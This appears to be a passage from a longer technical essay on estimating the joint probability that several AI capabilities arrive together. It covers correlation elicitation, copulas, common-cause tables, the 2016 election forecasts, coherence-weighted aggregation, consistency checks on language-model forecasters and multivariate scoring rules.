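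| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, planning, low costs | 80% | 85% | 75% | 51% |
| Low costs, planning, coding | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |

The order can't affect the true probability, so at least one answer is wrong. In the second row, low costs arrive in 60 of 100 futures. If all three capabilities arrive in 51 futures, as the first row implies, then coding and planning must both arrive in 51 of those 60, or 85%. But in the second row, that chance is only 72% (80% of 90%). She may decide that 85% is right, that low costs have a 71% chance instead of 60%, or that the 75% in the first row was too high. Averaging 51% and 43% wouldn't show her which answer was wrong.

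It also helps to ask how likely one capability is if another doesn't arrive. Suppose she gives planning a 70% chance overall. In her first row, coding and planning arrive together in 68 futures. That leaves planning arriving in only 2 of the 20 futures without coding, a 10% chance. If that seems implausibly low to her, either the 85% is too high or the 70% is too low.

People also tend to confuse a conditional probability with its reverse. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the known biases in judging dependence. In the example, the chance of planning given coding is 85%, but the chance of coding given planning is 97% (68 out of 70).

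The method needs only one answer per capability if the target is that all of them arrive. Other targets take more work. To calculate the chance that at least four of five capabilities arrive, a forecaster generally needs the chance of several patterns of hits and misses, and covering every pattern takes 31 probabilities. Later questions are also harder to answer than earlier ones.

### How well people judge dependence

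A forecaster can instead estimate a correlation directly, or answer a question that implies one. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, tested three methods on 58 business students, who judged how closely the monthly returns of shares and stock indexes moved together. Each student estimated the correlations and answered two other kinds of question:

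- If one return was higher in month A than in month B, how likely is it that the other was higher too?
- If one return is at its 70th percentile, what percentile do you expect for the other?

An answer of 60 to the second question implies a correlation of 0.5, because the expected percentile (60) is half as far from 50 as the known one (70).

| Pair | Actual correlation | Direct estimate | From comparing two months | From percentiles |
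|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The averages are in the right order, but they are too low for the two strongly related pairs. Individual students missed by about 0.25 whichever method they used, which is worse than the averages suggest. For the five AI skills with an 80% chance each, an error of that size in either direction from a correlation of 0.5 would put the chance of all five between 42% and 61%.

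*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two further experiments. Asking people directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and they found it easier than the others. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for consistency, according to Werner and colleagues. Asking for the probability of two things happening together was the least accurate, and the answers often implied impossible correlations.

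Other experiments suggest the opposite. Werner and colleagues describe one in which 14 experts judged relationships between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air over Alabama. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but the experts who answered conditional questions did better on average. The two groups had worked with slightly different models, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

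Forecasters don't have to choose, because they can translate one kind of answer into the other. If two quantities follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, and one of them turns out above its median, the chance that the other does too is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.8 gives 80%. Someone who proposes a correlation of 0.5 between coding and planning can therefore ask herself whether a better-than-expected result in coding would really make her put the odds of one in planning at two to one. Clemen and Reilly recommend cross-checks of this kind, and Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates across methods and across experts improves accuracy, with smaller gains from each addition.

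It isn't clear how far these results apply to AI. The students judged share prices, which have decades of monthly data behind them, while AI capabilities in 2030 will be a one-off outcome. Clemen and Reilly point out that questions comparing two cases become awkward for one-off events, because the expert has to imagine two separate worlds.

### Asking what follows from rapid progress

Forecasters can use conditional questions to connect capabilities with their consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 much like those in the LEAP survey. Respondents said how likely each scenario was to be the best match, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. These are the economists'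 answers.

| Scenario | Average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall | | 2.5% |

The answers fit together well. Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the overall forecast, although medians don't always combine this neatly. The answers were consistent partly because Karger and colleagues checked for contradictions and invited people to correct them. Even so, on some questions about a fifth of the economists gave ranges that the researchers couldn't reconcile and left out of the later analysis.

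This format lets readers replace the part they disagree with. Someone who accepts the economists' view of growth but gives rapid progress a 40% chance can recalculate the overall forecast, which rises only to about 2.7%. The answers also provide joint probabilities. The median economist gave growth a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5% if progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of both.

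Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing how fast AI will progress. They used a standard rule that splits a variance in two:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which scenario would come true. For growth to 2030, it accounts for 94.9% of the economists' variance, and the differences between scenarios account for 5.1%. Learning the right scenario would therefore reduce the standard deviation by only about 3% on average. Growth would be harder to predict under rapid progress, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 under slow or moderate progress.

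About 84% of the total variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about growth within a scenario contributes 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is contributes 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

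The scenarios may exaggerate this result. Each one combines research, software, writing and robots, so two economists can both forecast growth under "rapid progress" while imagining different capabilities. The calculation counts their disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. But if many people expect that combination, none of the scenarios described the future they have in mind. A separate question about growth with excellent software and mediocre robots would have been more useful to them.

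### Forecasting the common causes first

Instead of asking how coding depends on planning, a forecaster can ask what both depend on. Four drivers matter for almost any AI capability:

- computing power, which limits how large and how numerous training runs can be
- research methods, since one new training technique may improve many skills
- investment, which pays for both chips and researchers
- regulation, which could delay several capabilities at once

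Werner and colleagues describe the same approach for project budgets. People may find it hard to say how closely the costs of two activities move together, but easier to say how each cost would respond to a condition that affects both.

The forecaster first gives probabilities for the drivers, accounting for any links between them. For example, she might give investment a 70% chance of staying high, and a major new training method a 60% chance if investment stays high and 30% if it doesn't. These two drivers have four possible combinations, and for each one she separately estimates the probability of a large gain in each capability. She treats the capabilities as independent within a combination, so she can multiply their probabilities to get the chance that all the gains happen together.

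| Investment | New method | Chance of this world | Coding | Planning | Low costs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 42% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% |
| High | No | 28% | 85% | 60% | 75% | 38% |
| Low | Yes | 9% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 36% |
| Low | No | 21% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 5% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the chance of each world, gives a 46% chance that all three capabilities arrive. Multiplying their overall chances of 81%, 66% and 71% would have given 38%. If we learn that investment will stay high, the joint probability rises to 59%, or drops to 14% if we learn that investment will fall.

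The one-common-factor formula is a compact version of this table, with a single unnamed driver. Named drivers are easier to argue about. A forecaster who names them must also make a decision about events they might otherwise assume won't happen. The AI 2027 forecast, for example, assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

The main danger is that the table omits a driver that affects more than one capability. If coding and planning both depend on the supply of high-quality training data, and the table leaves that out, they will still tend to succeed or fail together within each row, and multiplying across the row will give a joint probability that is too low. To check for a missing driver, the forecaster can pick a row, suppose that coding has failed there, and ask whether she would lower her estimate for planning. If she would, the table is missing something that affects both.

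Adding drivers quickly makes the table unmanageable. Four drivers with two states each produce 16 worlds, and five capabilities would then need 80 conditional probabilities. One shortcut, which statisticians call a noisy-OR model, asks how likely each cause is to be sufficient by itself:

P(capability) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Here q₁ to qₙ are the chances that each cause present would be enough on its own, and q₀ is the chance that unlisted causes would be enough. Suppose a new model design has a 50% chance of producing reliable long-term memory, more computing power has a 40% chance, and unlisted causes have a 10% chance. If both listed causes are present, the chance of reliable long-term memory is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 73%. With ten listed causes, this method needs 11 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes.

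This shortcut may also suit the way people think. In an experiment by Werner and colleagues, participants learned from a simulation what made an imaginary rock float. They estimated most accurately when they answered noisy-OR questions, and least accurately when they gave conditional probabilities directly. But the formula is wrong for causes that work only in combination, such as a new training method that is useless without far more computing power.

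### Joining separate forecasts in a simulation

Forecasters often have a full range of dates for each capability and want to keep those ranges while adding dependence. A copula does this. It is a rule for how the *percentiles* of several quantities go together, regardless of what the quantities are. A theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959 guarantees that any joint distribution F can be split into the separate distributions F₁ to Fₙ and a copula C:

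F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The most commonly used copula is the Gaussian copula, which uses the dependence between correlated bell curves. The AI 2027 gaps model used one with a correlation of 0.7.

Suppose the forecaster has these three lognormal ranges for the number of years until each capability arrives, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

| Capability | Median | 80% interval | Score in one draw | Percentile | Years |
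|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.5 | 69th | 2.6 |
| Planning | 4 | 2 to 8 | −0.2 | 42nd | 3.6 |
| Low costs | 3 | 1 to 9 | 1.1 | 86th | 7.7 |

The last three columns show a single draw, which takes four steps:

1. Draw three bell-curve scores with the chosen correlation. Here the shared part is 0.6 and the private parts are 0.11, −0.88 and 0.96. Adding the shared part to each private part and multiplying by √0.5 gives the scores in the table.
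2. Convert each score to a percentile of the bell curve.
3. Find the date at that percentile in the capability's own range.
4. Record the result. In this draw, all three capabilities are ready after 7.7 years.

The computer repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the share of draws that meet the target is the joint probability. Rerunning the simulation with other correlations shows how much that probability depends on them.

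| Correlation | All three within 2 years | All three within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |

As in the earlier example of waiting times, the correlation matters most for the early target.

A forecaster can't choose each correlation independently, because some combinations are impossible. If coding and planning have a correlation of 0.9, and so do planning and low costs, then coding and low costs must have a correlation of at least 0.62. The more correlations a forecaster chooses, the more likely they are to form an impossible combination, which the forecaster has to correct before running the simulation.

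She can also work backwards from a joint probability to the correlations. Someone with no intuition about correlations may still think, for example, that the chance of all three within two years is about 6%, which here implies a correlation of 0.5. Analysts developed a formal version of this method for nuclear safety, after experts refused to estimate some of a model's coefficients directly. Werner and colleagues warn that many sets of inputs can fit the same output, so one such estimate rarely determines every correlation.

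### The 2016 American election

The 2016 American presidential election showed how forecasters can become overconfident when they allow too little for shared error. On the eve of the vote, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. Four other models that the *New York Times* tracked gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, although all five models used mostly the same polls.

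A presidential candidate must win enough states, so predicting the winner requires a joint forecast of state results. Polling errors in different states tend to have the same causes. Quartz's *The polls didn’t fail. We just chose to ignore the math* explains that a flaw in one pollster's method affects its polls in every state where it works, and that a problem in one place can mislead several pollsters.

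Suppose, as a simplified example, that a candidate leads by 3 points in each of ten equally important states and wins the election if her average lead is above zero. The polls in each state have a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 points.

| Correlation between the states' errors | Typical error in the average lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 84% |
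| 1 | 4.0 points | 77% |

If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and a modest lead looks almost certain to hold. The forecaster in the first row could be perfectly calibrated about every state and still be badly overconfident about the election.

Trump won in 2016 by taking Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where FiveThirtyEight had put his chances at 21.1%, 23% and 16.5%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 125, but Chance's *Epic Fail?* calls that figure unfair because FiveThirtyEight treated the states as correlated. In the one-factor model with a correlation of 0.75, the probability of all three upsets is about 9%, or 1 in 11. That correlation is only an example, since FiveThirtyEight didn't publish its full method.

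Correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between 71% and 99%. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) points out that FiveThirtyEight also adjusted the polls by about 1.5 points in Trump's favour. The neuroscientist Sam Wang's model, which came closest to certainty, included some shared error, but not much.

Narrow forecasts also change more than wide ones when the polls turn out to be wrong. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* compares two hypothetical models, one that gives Clinton a 99% chance of winning and one that gives her 70%. Accounting for a shared polling error of 4 points, the size of the error in Michigan, would have lowered the first forecast to 37% and the second to 47%.

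Trump's victory was about 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which gave Clinton a 71% chance, as under a forecast that gave her 99%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the 99% forecast, though one election can't prove that 71% was right.

### When extremes coincide

Two copulas can have the same correlation and still disagree about extreme outcomes. Tail dependence measures how often extremes coincide. For very high values of X and Y it is the limit, as u approaches 1, of

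P(Y is above its u-th quantile | X is above its u-th quantile)

With u = 0.99, for example, this is the chance that Y is in its top 1% when X is in its own top 1%. As u approaches 1, this chance falls to zero for a Gaussian copula unless the correlation is perfect, so sufficiently extreme outcomes become almost unrelated. The *t* copula multiplies all the scores in a draw by one random number, which is occasionally large, so they can all become extreme together. The comparison below uses a correlation of 0.5 for both copulas and 4 degrees of freedom for the *t* copula, a setting that makes large multipliers fairly common.

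| If one capability's gain is in its | Gaussian: chance that the other's is too | *t* copula: chance that the other's is too |
|---|---|---|
| top 5% | 24% | 34% |
| top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

Banks lost heavily by misjudging how likely loans were to default together. In 2000 David Li proposed using a Gaussian copula to estimate this likelihood, and the method became standard for securities built from many loans, including mortgages. The safest of these securities would lose money only if a large share of the loans defaulted at once. When house prices fell across the United States from 2006, many borrowers defaulted together, and securities with the highest credit ratings lost much of their value. The copula was only one of several faults, as the estimates of default rates and correlations also relied on data from years of rising house prices.

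A collapse in investment could plausibly hold back every AI capability, and AI systems that greatly speed up research could plausibly advance them all. Past data will contain few such events, if any, so forecasters have to estimate tail dependence by reasoning about causes. Werner and colleagues describe a method that Arbenz and Canestraro tried with actuaries. An expert lists the reasons why one quantity might be extreme, then judges how likely each reason is to make a second quantity extreme as well. Here is how the method might apply to AI, with invented numbers.

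| Why coding made an extreme gain | Chance that this is the reason | Chance that planning also makes one |
|---|---|---|
| AI sped up research in general | 40% | 60% |
| A new training method | 35% | 30% |
| Better coding data, or leaked test answers | 25% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 36%. If "extreme" means the top 5%, this figure is far above the Gaussian copula's 24% and close to the *t* copula's 34%, so a forecaster with these beliefs should use the *t* copula or raise the correlation.

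### If the dependence is a guess

Sceptics can fairly object that all three methods depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Correlations between benchmark scores can't replace them, because they mostly reflect newer systems beating older ones. Even specialists with plenty of data disagree about how strongly errors are correlated. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman found a correlation of only 0.43 between Trump's simulated vote shares in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. If Trump did 10 points better than expected in New Jersey, he would do only about 4 points better in Pennsylvania. Gelman thought that was too little. FiveThirtyEight had allowed for shared error in 2016, but may still have underestimated it in 2020.

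Multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the correlation is zero, which is also a guess. Zero is one of the less plausible values for capabilities that share chips, researchers and investors. It isn't a cautious choice either, because it makes success in every capability look too unlikely in AI forecasts, whereas it made Clinton's victory look too certain in 2016.

Assuming independence can also make a forecast too uncertain. Clemen and Reilly describe an imaginary airline owner deciding whether to buy a plane. In their simulation, higher prices tend to go with fewer hours flown, so their effects on profit partly offset each other. Treating all the inputs as independent leaves the expected profit almost unchanged at about $12,400, but raises the standard deviation of profit from about $20,200 to $23,600.

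They also tested how much a bad guess about the correlations would affect the forecast. Across all possible correlations, the standard deviation of the profit could range from about $9,500 to $45,200. They then changed their chosen correlations by 0.25 in either direction, the typical error in the student experiment. In half of the 76 versions that were mathematically possible, the standard deviation stayed within 13% of the original.

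A rough guess at the correlation also helps with the five AI skills. If the one-factor model is about right, a correlation between 0.25 and 0.75 narrows the probability of all five from 0–80% to 42–61%. That range excludes the probability calculated by assuming independence.

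## Checking and correcting a joint forecast

Forecasters can find some mistakes in a joint forecast long before its outcome is known. They can look for answers that contradict each other, compare the forecast with similar past projects, and test the same method on old data. Once enough outcomes are known, they can score whole sets of forecasts and check whether the assumed correlations were right.

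### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives coding an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, planning 70%, and both together 40%. By the limits on a joint probability, the chance of both must be at least 50%, so the three answers can't all be right. A common repair, the coherent approximation principle, replaces them with the nearest set of answers that obeys the rules of probability. The distance between the original answers p and the adjusted answers y is

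ι = √((p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²)

In this example the answers break the limit by 10 percentage points, and the nearest coherent set changes each answer by the same amount. The probability for coding falls to 76.7%, the probability for planning falls to 66.7%, and the probability for both rises to 43.3%. The distance ι between the original and corrected answers is about 0.06, and it measures how incoherent the forecaster was.

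Collins, Mandel and colleagues explain in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that this adjustment always reduces the total squared error of the set if the rules involve only adding and subtracting probabilities. If both capabilities arrive, the total here falls from 0.490 to 0.487, and if neither does, from 1.29 to 1.22. Individual answers can still get worse. If coding arrives, for example, the original 80% was better than the adjusted 76.7%.

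The guaranteed improvement can therefore be tiny, and coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. If a forecaster gives a large gain in coding an 80% chance and a large gain in planning a 70% chance, any joint probability from 50% to 70% passes the coherence check.

Averaging several people's answers can also create contradictions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that plain averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. If hardware specialists answer only about running costs, and everyone else answers only about all five skills together, the average for all five could easily be higher than the average for costs alone.

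### Giving coherent people more weight

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers, then gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. The resulting forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

In two experiments, 58 students judged the probability of statements on 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. One group saw the four statements together. The other group saw one statement from every topic before seeing a second from any of them, so they had to remember or reconstruct their earlier answers.

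Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the adjustment. They adjusted everyone's answers first, then compared a weighted average with a plain one. One of their formulas for the weights is

weight = e^(−β × ι)

A larger β gives incoherent forecasters less weight. Someone with the ι of 0.06 from the example above would get 56% of a perfectly coherent person's weight if β is 10, and 0.3% if β is 100. The largest reduction in average error from weighting was 21.4%, achieved with a different formula based on ranks.

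Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. People who knew that Armstrong was first gave matching answers without trying, while people who were guessing tended to contradict themselves. When the statements appeared together, guessers could make their answers match too. The method also has trouble with people who are certain but wrong, because their answers are just as coherent as those of people who are right.

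Coherence may reveal less about who is right on whether AI will master planning by 2030 than on questions whose answers some people already know. Coherence on other topics was also a poor guide. When Collins and colleagues weighted people's judgments on each topic by their coherence on the other 59, accuracy improved only slightly, and hardly at all when related statements had appeared together.

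The method has worked on real forecasts, though. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a version of it to nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjustment without weighting.

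### Do AI forecasters contradict themselves?

AI systems can answer thousands of related questions, which makes contradictions easy to count. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight models sets of related questions and applied ten checks to the answers. They counted a set of answers as a violation if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The table shows the results of four checks for OpenAI's o1-mini, on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles.

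| Check | Violations, website questions | Violations, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Both happen" is within its limits | 24% | 23% |
| "At least one happens" is within its limits | 48% | 48% |
| Product rule for two events | 41% | 66% |
| Product rule for three events | 30% | 54% |

The limits on the probability that both events happen are often wide, so a model's forecast can satisfy them without accounting for how the events are related. The product rule is stricter because it requires the chance of both events to equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A joint forecast built from conditional questions depends on this rule, and o1-mini's forecasts violated the two-event version about half the time.

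Models that followed the product rule more closely also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Across models, violations of the product rule for two events had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on website questions and 0.71 on news questions. Violations of the limits on the probability that at least one event happens had correlations of only 0.14 and −0.24. Part of the pattern arises because stronger models are better at both following the rules and forecasting accurately. The study also covered few models, all from 2024.

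Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini a question and several related ones, then adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

The guarantee described by Collins and colleagues covers the total error on a whole set of answers, whereas this system kept only the adjusted answer to the original question, so its result doesn't contradict the guarantee. If the original answer was good and the related ones were bad, the adjustment made the original answer worse. A forecaster who finds a contradiction should therefore work out which answer is wrong before using a formula to spread the correction across the answers.

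### Questions about two events at once

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared joint forecasts with what happened, rather than only checking whether they were consistent. It is a regularly updated set of 1,000 forecasting questions for AI systems. In the original design, half of them combined two ordinary questions and asked for the probability of each of the four possible results: both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

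A record high for the American stock market and a Spanish victory in the next men's World Cup are nearly independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives roughly the chance that both happen. This doesn't work for a record high and an American recession, because they are closely related.

The AI models of 2024 did badly on the combined questions. It is hard to say how much better people would have done, because Karger and colleagues didn't ask people these questions. They calculated the human figures from people's answers to the separate questions, assuming the events were independent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well people judge dependence between events.

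### Past projects that needed several new technologies

Reference-class forecasting starts from the record of similar projects instead of the details of the current one. The forecaster chooses a group of past projects and uses the spread of their results as a first forecast, which she then changes only for good reasons.

Suppose ten past projects each needed several new technologies at once. Dividing the time each project took by the time its planners expected gives 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0. For a new project planned to take four years, these ratios give a median forecast of 5.8 years, and the middle eight give a range of 4.4 to 10 years. Each past project finished only when its last technology was ready, so the ratios already include the effect of any tendency for technologies to be late together, and the forecaster doesn't have to estimate that correlation.

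Weapons programmes are a useful reference class for joint forecasts. GAO reviews in the 2000s found that development costs grew much more in programmes that began with immature technologies than in those that began with mature ones. GAO generally wants a prototype to work in realistic conditions before a programme commits to a full design.

The American aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* shows what can happen otherwise. The Pentagon had planned to introduce new technologies over several ships, but in 2002 it decided to put most of them into one. The *Ford* got new catapults, arresting gear, radar and weapons elevators. The Navy received the ship in 2017, more than a year late, and the last elevator wasn't ready until late 2021. With only three of the four systems working, the ship still couldn't have done everything the Navy wanted.

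Immature technology may not explain the whole difference in cost growth. Programmes that start with unproven technologies are often more ambitious in other ways, so they might have gone over budget anyway. Cancelled programmes can drop out of the averages, which makes the record look better than it was. Contractors and officials also have reasons to quote low costs when they seek approval, and an AI forecaster who isn't asking for money may not share that bias.

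Expert forecasts of energy costs can be far off too. Farmer and Lafond note in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The comparison with weapons applies only partly to AI. Shipbuilders must fit all the new systems into one hull, and changing the design late is expensive. An AI company can release a model that codes well and plans badly, then improve it a few months later. A single training method can also improve many skills at once, whereas progress on a catapult doesn't help with an elevator. But a forecast that one AI system will code, plan, cope with vague instructions and run cheaply still resembles the *Ford*, since it fails if any part is late. Large software projects that had to replace several working systems at once are probably a closer match than ships.

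### Replaying old forecasts

A forecaster can also test a method on past data. She fits it to the data available in, say, 2022, forecasts 2023 and 2024, and compares the forecasts with what happened. She can repeat this from many starting dates and use the errors to judge how wide her ranges should be.

Farmer and Lafond did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. Their model says that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend μ plus a random shock n:

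yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The forecast simply extends the average change over the last m years. If shocks in different years are unrelated, the expected squared error τ years ahead, divided by the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from misestimating the trend, which causes an error that grows in proportion to the time ahead. The fraction at the front allows for estimating the size of the shocks from only m years. The table gives the square root of the result, so a value of 3 means a typical error three times the size of a typical yearly shock.

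| Years ahead | Trend and shock size known exactly | Estimated from 16 years | Estimated from 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.7 |

A forecaster who treats a trend estimated from five years of data as exact will give ten-year ranges less than half as wide as they should be.

Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 replayed forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

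The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. In 2013 solar panels cost 82 cents per watt, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Assuming that shocks don't persist lowers this to 1.3%, and also assuming that the trend is known exactly lowers it to 0.3%. All three forecasts have the same median price for 2030, about 15 cents per watt.

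Even these ranges may be somewhat too narrow for a technology whose future is unknown. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. At horizons beyond 11 years, the remaining 53 technologies also tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast.

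### Replaying several forecasts together

Farmer and Lafond's method gives good ranges for one technology, but it doesn't estimate how errors on different technologies are related. They removed near-duplicates from their data and pooled the errors of the rest. When they calculated the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a rival technology, they assumed the two costs were independent.

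That assumption is doubtful for many of their technologies. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and the records for these end around 1972 because they come from one book published that year. A change in oil prices could have moved many of those costs together. The errors therefore provide less evidence than errors from 53 independent technologies would. The same problem affects the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey.

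A joint forecast also requires keeping errors from the same starting date together. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's best scores to be 70 on a coding test and 60 on a planning test, and wants to estimate the chance that they reach 75 and 65 respectively. She has tested her method by making forecasts from four earlier starting dates.

| Replay | Error on coding | Error on planning | Coding forecast plus error | Planning forecast plus error | Both reach the threshold? |
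|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +6 | 78 | 66 | Yes |
| 2 | −5 | −2 | 65 | 58 | No |
| 3 | +10 | +12 | 80 | 72 | Yes |
| 4 | −3 | −6 | 67 | 54 | No |

Each test reaches its threshold in two of the four rows, and they are the same two rows, so the estimated joint probability is 50%. If she had shuffled each column separately, the joint probability would have been 25%. Keeping the rows intact preserves the dependence between the tests, so she doesn't have to choose a correlation or a copula.

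Four replays are far too few for a reliable estimate, and adding more starting dates helps less than it seems to because the forecasts overlap. Three-year forecasts from 2021 and 2022 share two years of outcomes, so a surprise in those years affects both. To account for this overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of histories of the same length as the real one, replayed the forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors looked unusual compared with the simulated ones.

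Replays can also use information that nobody had at the time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests forecasts of costs based on the total amount produced, and it assumes that future production is known. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a real forecaster would have to predict production too and would make larger errors. An AI forecaster who replays 2022 with benchmarks that became popular in 2025 has a similar advantage, because she already knows which benchmarks turned out to be worth following.

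Records of AI performance are also short. Farmer and Lafond needed at least six years of data before making their first forecast, and AI systems reach the maximum score on many benchmarks sooner than that. Forecasters can pool errors from many benchmarks, as Farmer and Lafond did with technologies, or use a longer-lived measure such as the time horizon. But neither approach gives them many separate periods in which to check whether several capabilities surprised people at the same time.

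### Scoring the whole set

Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% chance of a large gain in coding and an 80% chance of one in planning. One treats the gains as independent and puts the chance of both at 64%, while the other assumes a correlation of 0.5 between coding and planning scores and puts it at 69%. If their coding and planning forecasts are graded separately, the two forecasters will get identical grades however many outcomes come in.

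ForecastBench's combined questions can distinguish the two forecasters because they score forecasts of all four possible results. But if 69% is right, the independent forecaster's average Brier score will be only about 2% worse. It would take about 320 unrelated pairs of capabilities for the average difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

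Full ranges contain more information than yes-or-no answers, and statisticians have scores for several ranges at once. One is the energy score. If y is the list of actual outcomes, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the joint forecast, the score is

average distance from X to y − ½ × average distance from X to X′

The first term rewards forecasts whose draws are close to what happened. The second gives credit for spread, so a forecaster can't improve her expected score by pretending to be more certain than she is. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true joint distribution.

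A bad best guess worsens the energy score a lot, but a wrong correlation worsens it only a little. For two quantities with bell-curve errors of equal size and a true correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who assumes independence gets an expected energy score only 0.9% worse than the ideal.

The variogram score looks at the differences between outcomes instead. For each pair of quantities i and j, it compares the actual gap with the gap that the forecast led people to expect, then adds up the squared errors:

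sum over all pairs of ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^q − average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^q )²

The forecaster chooses the power q. If two capabilities tend to beat or miss expectations together, the gap between their surprises will usually be small, and a forecast that assumes independence will overestimate it. With q = 2 in the same example, the expected score of a forecaster who assumes independence is 50% worse than the ideal. About 32 unrelated pairs of outcomes would be enough to tell the forecasts apart, a tenth of the number needed with yes-or-no questions.

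The variogram score can also miss errors, because it depends only on the gaps between benchmarks. Adding ten points to the forecast for every benchmark would leave the score unchanged, even if it made the forecast far too optimistic. The score is best used alongside separate scores for each capability, which can detect this error.

Even 32 pairs are hard to collect, because the pairs have to be unrelated to each other, and capability forecasts that resolve in the same year depend on the same conditions. A good score on the first few joint forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster chose the right correlation.

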